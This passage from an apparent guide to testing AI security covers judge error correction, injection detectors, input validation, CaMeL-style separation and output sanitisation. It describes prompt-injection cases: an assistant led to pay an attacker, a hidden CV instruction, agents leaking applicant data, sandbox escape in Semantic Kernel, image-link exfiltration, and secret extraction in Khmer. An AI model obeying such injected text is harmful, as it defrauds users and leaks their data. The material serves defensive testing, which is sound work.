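Tests of agents also need a rule for actions that are attempted but blocked. Suppose a prompt injection gets a banking assistant to try to pay the attacker, but a permission check stops the transfer. A judge that reads tool calls would count the attack as a success, while one that reads the account balance would not. WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, reports both how often an attack diverts the agent and how often the agent completes the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cautiously counts any diversion as a success. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) reports attempts and successes separately, which is the better practice. The permission check is part of the system under test, so the system withstood the attack. But the model followed the attacker's instructions, and a later version with looser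 permissions would send the money.

### How judge errors change the score

Judges make two kinds of error, and testers need to measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge detects. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Suppose that 2% of attacks really succeed, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. In a run of 1,000 attacks, the expected counts are:

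| | Judged successful | Judged failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Really failed | 29.4 | 950.6 | 980 |
| Total | 47.4 | 952.6 | 1,000 |

The reported attack success rate is about 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the "successes" are false alarms. In general:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

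true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

(4.74% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 2%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in the example, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true attack success rate of about 23%. Systems close to release should be well below that, so their measured rates will usually be too high. A system that resisted every attack would still have a measured rate of about 3%.

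Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. If a suite tries each attack ten times and counts it as successful when the judge flags any attempt, a false-positive rate of 3% gives an attack that never works a 26% chance of being counted as successful, assuming the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request rather than stopping at the first.

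Using the same judge for two systems doesn't make their scores comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One system scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore advise testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

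A judge's errors can hide much of an attack's effect. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports that jailbreaks lowered the average safety score of 39 text models by 19.81 percentage points. The same judge scored answers before and after the attacks. MLCommons estimates that the judge marked 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe, and considers these error rates too high for high-stakes decisions. If the rates were the same in both runs, the measured drop would be only 53% of the real one, which would be about 37 points.

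### How reliable judges are

Recent studies have found large differences between judges. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models use the same rubric to classify the same 900 answers to jailbreak attempts. The share they classified as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models accounted for most of the spread, because they often classified harmful answers as evasive when the attack had disguised them as fiction or history. Without those three, the highest rate was twice the lowest.

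On a second set of 900 answers, one of the small models labelled none as compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge 78% of the time. Most of the answers were refusals, which are easy to recognise. A judge can therefore have a high rate of agreement and still miss rare successes. Bin Safi recommends printing how often each judge used each category, which takes no extra effort and would have exposed this failure immediately.

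Style can mislead judges even when the content stays the same. Zhou and colleagues took 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals and added fixed pieces of text before or after them. A short refusal placed before an unchanged harmful answer reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to a claim of educational purpose, which reversed 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts. Repeating the test didn't help much, since most of the errors recurred every time. When the researchers changed the rubric to tell GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, the share of reversed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

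Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in *Know Thy Judge*, which tested four trained judges on 100 answers. Rewriting the answers as stories raised the share of harmful answers that one judge missed from 12% to 36%, although the human labels didn't change. Another judge, WildGuard, was the most accurate of the four on the original answers, missing only 2% of the harmful ones, but it missed all of them when harmless text was added around the answers. A developer could be misled in the same way, without any attack on the judge, if a new version of a model adds more disclaimers to its harmful answers.

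*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. It compares four trained judges with 6,642 human labels of answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Averaging their scores didn't solve the problem, and for some requests they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. But the sample contained only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and people rated 5,205 of these harmless and 1,437 harmful. This filter removed most plain refusals, so the result applies to difficult cases, not to a whole test run.

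Other judges have done much better on hard cases. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a check of 80 answers to prompts on which its judge had scored two similar models differently. The researchers labelled the answers themselves and agreed with the judge 91% of the time, though the sample is small.

Timm and colleagues' judge uses a language model to score each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contains. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores reach a set level. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. These misses can change which jailbreaks are classed as universal, because a universal jailbreak must be judged successful on more than 75% of the requests in a field such as biology or chemistry. If the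 misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 76%, just above the cutoff. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, it would score 67% and not be classed as universal.

### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, testers have people label a sample of answers and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, people labeled 500 answers. They marked 186 as unsafe, and the judge caught 183 of these, a sensitivity of 98.4%. The judge also flagged 43 of the 314 answers that people marked as safe, a false-positive rate of 13.7%. If the same judge later measured an attack success rate of 20%, correcting for these error rates would lower it to 7.4%.

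When successes are rare, the correction depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate. In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 3% gave a corrected rate of 2%. With the same observed score, a false-positive rate of 2% would give a corrected rate of 3.1%, and one of 4% would give 0.9%. Testers therefore need many labelled examples of failed attacks to estimate the false-positive rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, one estimate of this kind was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Researchers sometimes round negative rates up to zero, but the resulting zero is not evidence that no attack succeeded.

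The sample should come from the system and attacks being tested. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing a calibration for another model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. The studies of style give reason to doubt that. Balancing the sample by the judge's verdicts, as Timm and colleagues did for part of theirs, overrepresents flagged answers. Unless testers reweight the results, the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate will both look higher than they are.

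Human labellers disagree too. Lee and colleagues assume that testers have settled any disagreement beforehand. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts who labelled 700 answers agreed on 93.4%, and language-model judges agreed with one or the other of them on 88.5% to 97.1%. Bin Safi's labellers agreed on 85% of one shared sample and 79% of another. When people disagree this often, testers can't reliably use their labels to tell whether a judge's false-positive rate is 2% or 4%.

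Some ways of settling disagreements between the judge and human labellers also make the judge look more accurate than it is. Timm and colleagues had people recheck every answer on which the judge and the human label differed, without showing them the earlier verdicts. This can correct real mistakes, but each label had only two possible values, so any label that changed would then match the judge's verdict. Nobody rechecked the answers that the judge and the labeller had both got wrong. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would help to find these shared mistakes.

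Part of the disagreement comes from an incomplete definition of success, which testers can fix. When asked how to steal card data, some models in Bin Safi's study explained how to protect it. A ruling that such answers were evasive rather than refusals raised agreement among three judges on contested answers from 49% to 74%. Testers can calculate the attack success rate twice, counting answers still in dispute first as failures and then as successes, to see whether the choice changes the test's outcome.

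## Checking what goes into the model (input validation)

Input validation means checking data before it reaches the model, and rejecting whatever breaks the rules or converting it to a standard form (normalising). These checks apply to every input, so a test has to count the legitimate inputs they block as well as the attacks they stop.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats input validation as part of "sanitisation", which it defines as cleaning and validating data or inputs. The term covers both training data and live requests. In ETSI's guide to the standard, a chatbot's operator sanitises incoming prompts to make injection less likely, while a fraud detector's developer sanitises training records. The two jobs need different tests. If a developer fails to clean the training data, the error ends up in the model's parameters, where it is hard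 to find. Input validation runs on every request, so testers can send an input and see the result immediately.

Input validation also differs from topic guardrails and access control. A bank may want its chatbot to avoid medical questions, but a question about headaches is still valid input. A correctly formatted request for another customer's bank statement also passes validation, so access control, which limits who can see which data, has to block it.

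### Type, size and schema

The first checks are the same as in other software. The software company SAP distinguishes syntactic checks, which cover a value's type, length, allowed characters and range, from semantic checks, which ask whether the value makes sense in context. A refund request for £40, for example, may pass the syntactic checks but fail a semantic check because the customer paid less than that. OWASP requires developers to check structured data against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* recommends listing what the system accepts (an allow-list) over listing what it rejects (a deny-list).

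These checks stop malformed requests, unexpected fields and inputs long enough to exhaust a system's memory or budget. They can also prevent prompt injection through a narrow field, because a field that accepts only a date will reject an instruction. But they miss hostile input that has the correct form, such as an injection in a support ticket, which has to accept free text.

Testers try values on both sides of each limit. If a message can have up to 10,000 characters, they send one with 10,000 and another with 10,001. They also try empty messages, missing fields and numbers written as words. Length limits should also count tokens, because some scripts and random strings use far more tokens per character than English prose. GitHub (2022) warns that attackers can always bypass checks that run in the user's browser, so testers should send requests straight to the server. It also recommends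 dedicated tests for validation code, since ordinary tests may never trigger it. Testers should also check that valid inputs are accepted, including surnames with apostrophes and the longest contract a real customer is likely to upload.

### Character encoding

Two pieces of text can look identical on screen but differ as data. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, has one number for the Latin "a" and another for the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. It also includes invisible characters. Attackers can use lookalikes to get a forbidden phrase past a filter, or invisible characters to hide text from people but not from the model.

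Normalisation removes some of these differences. For example, a common form called NFKC turns the wide Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting into ordinary ones. However, it doesn't change Cyrillic lookalikes, decode Morse code or translate rare languages.

Normalisation should come before any check on content, and the model should receive the normalised text. Otherwise the filter checks different text from what the model receives. Testers can check for this by sending the same phrase in several encodings and recording what reaches the filter and the model. They also need legitimate text that normalisation could damage. For example, NFKC turns "x²" into "x2", which ruins a formula, and deleting every invisible character will misspell some Persian words.

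### Files and hidden text

Before a language model can read a PDF or a spreadsheet, a program called a parser has to extract the text. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, recommends accepting only the file types a site needs and limiting their size. A file can have a false name or stated size, so MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, includes the file's actual size and type among the properties to check. MITRE also suggests making parsing a separate layer between raw input and the rest of the program. This matters because attackers can target the parser itself. OWASP tells testers to send malformed and hostile files through every route into the system, such as uploads and web crawling, and look for crashes and ways to take over the parser.

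A parser may also extract text that people can't see. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. One countermeasure is to turn each page into an image, run text recognition on it, and compare the result with what the parser extracted. Any text that appears only in the parser's version was probably invisible on the page.

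This comparison can't stop an instruction written in visible text. It can also block harmless documents, because many scanned PDFs contain an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable, and some files include image descriptions for blind readers. Testers should upload both kinds, along with documents that contain hidden instructions.

### Unusual values

Many predictive models take numbers and will usually produce a prediction from any number in the right format. Range checks reject impossible values, such as a negative age. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, including unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own.

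A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average input, adjusted for how the values usually vary together. For two values x and y, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from its average, and with correlation ρ between them:

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose payment size and customer income have a correlation of 0.9. If a payment and the customer's income are both two standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance from the average is about 2.1. If the payment is the same but the income is two standard deviations below average, the distance is about 8.9. A range check that allows three standard deviations would accept both cases.

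The measure misses attacks that stay close to normal data, such as small evasive changes or fraud that copies an ordinary customer's habits. It also flags people who are unusual for innocent reasons, like the first customers in a new country. A test therefore needs ordinary inputs that were not in the training data, rare but genuine inputs, and evasion attacks. Testers should report false alarms on the rare genuine inputs separately.

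### Source labels

A system that retrieves text can label it with its source, such as a company manual or an unknown web page. The system can then check web pages more strictly than manuals and mark in the prompt where outside text begins and ends. According to David C, marking makes injection harder. It can't prevent it, because nothing forces the model to act on the label.

The software should base the label on where it fetched the text, never on what the text says about itself, since an attacker can write "from the legal department" at the top of a document. OWASP recommends forging a document's source, date and author to see whether the system trusts the document more. Testers should also send genuine documents with missing labels, because the system may wrongly reject them.

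### Injection classifiers

Unlike the checks described so far, an injection classifier, or detector, is meant to judge a text by what it instructs the model to do. It is usually a small language model, trained on examples, that gives each text a score. The system blocks texts that score above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors at settings that produce few false alarms.

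*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen detectors on text that tools return to agents. To collect harmless text, Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack and no language model, which produced 339 outputs. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output hostile if it differed from the clean version. A second set of text came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and a third came from BIPIA, a benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and code.

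The table shows six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default cutoff and count a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. The last three columns show the share of attacks caught when the cutoff allows 1% false alarms on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
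|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo at the same rate of false alarms. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though it had seen those attacks as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so having trained on the attacks didn't help. Horizon-Labs had trained on documents and tool outputs with planted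 instructions, and Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the training data examined. The form of the training inputs seems to matter more than the particular attacks in them.

PIGuard stopped every replayed attack in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but Liu's results suggest that at its default cutoff it also stops a large share of legitimate work. It gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a tool output that only confirmed a password update.

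Field names in tool outputs cause some false alarms. When Liu removed them from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with little change in the share of attacks it caught. But when the cutoff was set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

Results for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 vary widely between tests. In Liu's study, the larger version rarely flagged harmless tool outputs and caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version on 47,611 examples from a mixture of benchmarks. At a cutoff of 0.5, the detector missed 93.2% of attacks and flagged 10.0% of harmless inputs. The mixture probably explains much of the difference, because 86% of its attacks came from BIPIA, where the detector also did badly in Liu's study.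 On the long documents in *LongPIBench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 missed no attacks in research papers, CVs or emails, but it flagged 75% of the harmless papers, 41% of the CVs and 95% of the emails.

Large language models used as detectors also miss attacks and flag harmless inputs. In the study by Lan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless inputs. It took almost four seconds per input, compared with less than 0.05 seconds for Prompt Guard 2. Results also depend on how the detector's instructions are worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions, with which the detector caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. With the version that caught 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless BIPIA emails.

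Developers should therefore test a detector on their own system's text. They can use Liu's method, replaying ordinary tasks without an attack and counting how many the detector would block. They should choose the cutoff on one sample and measure the results on another. Liu used the same data for both, which makes the detectors' results look better than they would on new data. The harmless inputs should include some that look suspicious, such as a security bulletin that quotes an injection. The attacks should include requests for unrelated but harmless tasks, because every detector except PIGuard missed most such requests in BIPIA. The detection rate holds only for the attacks in the test, and attackers who adapt to the detector will lower it.

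### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are hostile, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. The detector would flag 950 hostile requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

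| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (under 9%) are correct. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, just under half of its flags would be correct. Catching every attack at the original false-alarm rate would add only 50 correct flags, so reducing false alarms does much more to make a flag trustworthy.

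Benchmarks hide this because attacks make up a large share of their examples. *Gate AI* (2026), a study of a commercial detector, reports an F1 score of 97.4% at a 1% false-positive rate on 16 public benchmarks. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged requests that are attacks. The detector in the example would have an F1 of 97% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, but 16% on the million requests. *Gate AI* also warns that its detector's underlying models may have been trained on the benchmarks, which could inflate the results.

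The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system handles flagged requests. If a person reviews every flag and each review takes a minute, the flags in the example take 182 hours to review. If the system blocks flagged requests automatically, 1% of honest requests fail. False alarms are more likely in an agent's task because the detector checks many texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads 20 harmless tool outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

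Lan and colleagues tested a common remedy, in which a fast detector decides the clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a slower reviewer, here GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the three detectors they tested had to send about 92% of inputs to the reviewer, and the combined systems still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. The researchers had set the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, and it flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in the calibration data. A less cautious reviewer would block fewer harmless inputs but miss more attacks. Attacks also made up 88% of the benchmark examples, far more than in normal traffic.

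### The argument that validation cannot solve prompt injection

Better detectors may reduce these errors, but there is an argument that no input check can eliminate prompt injection. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, starts from the same comparison with SQL injection as Vassilev and colleagues. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A database that receives a command and the user's data separately never treats the data as a command.
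2. A language model only predicts the next token from a single sequence, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data.
3. Whether a piece of text works as an instruction therefore depends on how the model interprets it, and there are endless ways to phrase any instruction.
4. An input check has to recognise instructions by their meaning, but no list of forbidden phrases or set of training examples can cover every phrasing.
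5. Input checks can therefore make prompt injection less likely but cannot rule it out.

The second premise is true of current language models. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark which text is data, but both methods only change how likely the model is to obey an injection. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been.

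The fourth premise is easier to dispute, because a good enough detector might recognise any instruction that the model would follow, even in a phrasing it hasn't seen. But the most capable detectors are language models themselves, so an injection may mislead them too. Even a detector that recognised every instruction wouldn't be enough for open-ended requests like those Ma and colleagues tested, where an attack can look just like an instruction that the user wants the agent to follow.

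The argument does not apply to narrow inputs such as dates, where a check can exclude every instruction. It also assumes that the model reading the untrusted text decides what the system does. David C therefore recommends limiting the system's actions with ordinary software instead of relying on filters. One simple rule, from a discussion involving the programmer Simon Willison, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools that the company would let strangers use.

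### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts the missing boundary outside the model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him the time of a meeting:

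1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the chat to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The quarantined model returns an address, and the interpreter tags it with where it came from and who may read it.
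4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tags against the system's security policies and allows or refuses the action.

An injection in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the chat. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The tags and policies are meant to catch this, for example by blocking messages to an address from an untrusted source.

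In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where a lead agent delegates to specialists. Co-author Ilia Shumailov also helped develop CaMeL. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among the specialists and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. In the table of attack success rates, Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL for teams.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
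|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the applicant database couldn't change the plan of the agent that read it or of the lead agent. But the lead agent put the summary, including the injection, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

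Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data.

This protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output format. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

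GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would have made it less useful with no measured gain in security. But the benchmark covers only some attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger ones may succeed. The main reason to use CaMeL despite the lost usefulness is that its protection of the program doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and found that most were either insecure or made the agent much less useful, but some that restricted the agent's actions protected it from generated attacks.

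The protection has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any security policies, so the results show only that injections couldn't add actions. Injections might still corrupt the data used in permitted actions. Untrusted text can also influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The design handles open-ended requests poorly. For example, the privileged model can't plan how to complete the items on a to-do list it isn't allowed to read.

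CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a simplified representation of every path the program could take, then tests these paths against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives it as a counterexample and revises the program. This avoids discovering the problem halfway through a task, but CaMeLoT can reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

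Testers can check the interpreter directly, as they do with tool permissions. They can give it a program that passes a tool's output to another agent as an instruction, or one that sends private data to a forbidden recipient. The interpreter should block both every time. Testers should also run the product's normal tasks and count how many the interpreter blocks. These tests don't cover the text the quarantined model writes, which may include a false summary or a malicious link.

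## Cleaning what comes out of the model (output sanitisation)

Output sanitisation makes a model's output safe for the program or person that receives it, by encoding, removing or rejecting parts of it. It treats model output as untrusted data, because anyone who can influence what a model reads, for example through prompt injection, can influence what it writes. If another program acts on that text, they gain some control over that program. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its output before another part of the system acts on it.

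Content moderation, unlike sanitisation, aims to stop text that would offend readers or help them do harm. A polite and accurate answer can pass moderation and still contain a link that sends the user's data to an attacker. Forcing output into a fixed format, such as a form with named fields, doesn't make it safe either, because a correctly formatted field may contain an attacker's account number. Sanitisation also doesn't check whether the output is true. A refund policy invented by a chatbot may be safe to display. OWASP treats such errors as a separate problem, overreliance on the model.

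### The same text in different receivers

How to clean a model's output depends on the system receiving it, because each system gives certain characters a special meaning. Suppose a support assistant copies a customer's business name, `@Home & O'Brien <Leeds>`, from an email. The name can cause trouble almost anywhere the assistant sends it, even though nobody is attacking the system.

| Receiver | What can go wrong | Treatment |
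|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser takes `<Leeds>` for a formatting tag and doesn't show it | Encode special characters, so that `<` becomes `&lt;` |
| Database query | The apostrophe ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command | Use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately |
| Shell (command line) | `&` starts a new command, and `<` tells the shell to read a file | Start the program without a shell and pass it the name as a single argument |
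| Spreadsheet | A cell that begins with `@` may count as a formula | Mark the cell as text |
| Tool call | The name may belong to a customer whose records the user has no right to see | Check it against the records the user may access |

A treatment that works for one receiver can be useless or harmful for another. Encoding for a web page leaves the `@` unchanged, so it doesn't protect a spreadsheet. If the system encodes the name before storing it, the customer may get a letter addressed to `@Home &amp; O'Brien`. Developers should therefore store the original text and convert it at the last step, when they know where it is going, instead of relying on a single filter directly after the model.

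Parameterised queries only help when the model supplies a value. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chat feature writes the whole database command, and a user asks it to delete every table. The command is correctly formed, so there is nothing to encode. The developer has to limit what the feature can do, for example by giving it a read-only database account.

### Allowlists, schemas and sandboxes

When the output names a link to open or a tool to call, an allowlist is usually the safest check. The system can refuse calls to any tool the current task doesn't need and remove links outside a few approved domains. A schema can restrict values in the same way. For example, a city field could accept only the cities in the company's database instead of any text.

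That difference mattered in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft (2026) used it to build a test agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed "Paris" to a search function, which inserted it into a line of code and ran the line. The function accepted any text as a city, including text that contained code. The framework checked each line against a list of dangerous names, but the researchers found others that weren't on the list and used them to start a program on the agent's computer. The repaired version relies mainly on allowlists, which permit only simple operations such as comparisons and arithmetic.

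Microsoft found another flaw in the framework's sandbox, an isolated environment for running generated code. The sandbox had its own file system, but the developers had accidentally given the model a tool that copied files out of it. An injected prompt could make the model create a program inside the sandbox and copy it to a folder on the host computer, which would run it at the next sign-in. The function that copied files into the sandbox could expose passwords stored on the host.

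To fix the first problem, Microsoft took the tool away from the model. It also added a check that works out the destination's full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. The sandbox's isolation had not failed, so a test that only ran hostile code inside it would have found nothing. Testers also need to attack every tool that moves data across the boundary.

Sandboxes are most important for coding assistants, because they are meant to produce executable code. A filter that removed every command for deleting files or opening a network connection would break many legitimate programs. Developers can still encode the code for display on a web page, so that the browser shows it instead of running it. To run it, they need a sandbox with no real credentials and no more network access than the task requires. Testers can then supply code that tries to read a file outside the sandbox,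 contact a server the testers control or use up all the memory. They should also check that ordinary programs finish normally.

Even a perfect sandbox can't protect someone who copies model-generated code into a product. OWASP warns that this code may have security flaws or name software packages that don't exist, which can lead developers to download malware. A system can check package names against an approved list, but finding flaws in the code requires a code review.

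### Redaction

Redaction removes personal data and secrets from the output. Exact matching finds known secrets, such as the system's own access keys. Pattern matching finds data in a standard format, such as card numbers, and trained classifiers look for names and addresses.

Patterns can cause many false alarms, since a 16-digit order number looks like a card number. Card numbers include a check digit computed from the other digits. Checking it removes about 90% of these false alarms without missing genuine card numbers, because only about one in ten random numbers has the right check digit. But redaction software can't determine from the number alone whether the reader is allowed to see it. A bank's chatbot has to show customers their own account numbers, so its redaction software must compare each number with the current customer's records.

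Filters that match patterns can miss sensitive information when the model expresses it in a different form. A model can write digits as words, translate a secret, split a number across two answers, or reveal that one employee earns twice as much as another without giving either salary. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people tried to extract planted secrets from simulated applications. The same prompt sometimes worked and sometimes failed. IMDA suggests that varied outputs may get past guards that look for particular tokens.

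One participant in the challenge needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get a secret in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. One comparison can't show how much weaker the protection is in Khmer, but it is a good reason to test redaction in every language the model can write, even if the product officially supports only English.

Tests should ask for planted secrets in encoded, translated and partial forms. No set of filter patterns can cover every paraphrase, so it is more reliable to give the model only data the user is allowed to see.

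### Testing the sanitiser

Testers can check a sanitiser on its own by replacing the model with a stub, a small program that returns prepared text. These tests are fast and repeatable, and they cover outputs that the current model rarely writes but a later one might. They also keep testers from crediting the sanitiser when the model itself refuses to write a dangerous link.

The whole system still needs testing, because text may bypass the sanitiser, for example through an email notification or an internal page where staff read old conversations. Testers can plant a unique, harmless string in dummy data and trace where it goes. The string may be fine in the user's answer, but if it appears in a request to an outside server, data has leaked.

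Testers also have to monitor the network traffic that leaves the AI service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that let an attacker steal data from a user's inbox by sending an email. The service itself sent the request carrying the data, so monitoring on the user's computer could miss it.

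The tests also need harmless outputs that sanitisation must leave unchanged. Useful cases include names with apostrophes, code samples, formulas, tables and links to the company's own help pages. Testers can compare the original text, character by character, with what the receiver displays or stores.

Consider a bank's support chatbot that displays its answers on a web page. The threat is that an injected document makes the chatbot include an image whose address contains a customer's account number. Browsers load images automatically, so the number would reach whoever controls that address. The test runs as follows:

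1. The tester puts the dummy account number TEST-48213 in a made-up customer record and sets up a server that logs every request.
2. A stub returns an answer with the customer's balance, a link to the bank's help page, and an image address that leads to the test server and ends in the account number.
3. The bank's real sanitiser and web page process the answer, and an automated browser opens it.
4. The finished page shows the balance and the help link, but no image.
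5. The server's log contains one request ending in TEST-48213.

The system fails the test because it has already sent the account number to the test server, even though the finished page looks clean. To pass, it must show the balance and the link and send no request to the test server. The tester should then repeat the test with the address written in every form the page accepts, and with an ordinary link in place of the image.

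### EchoLeak

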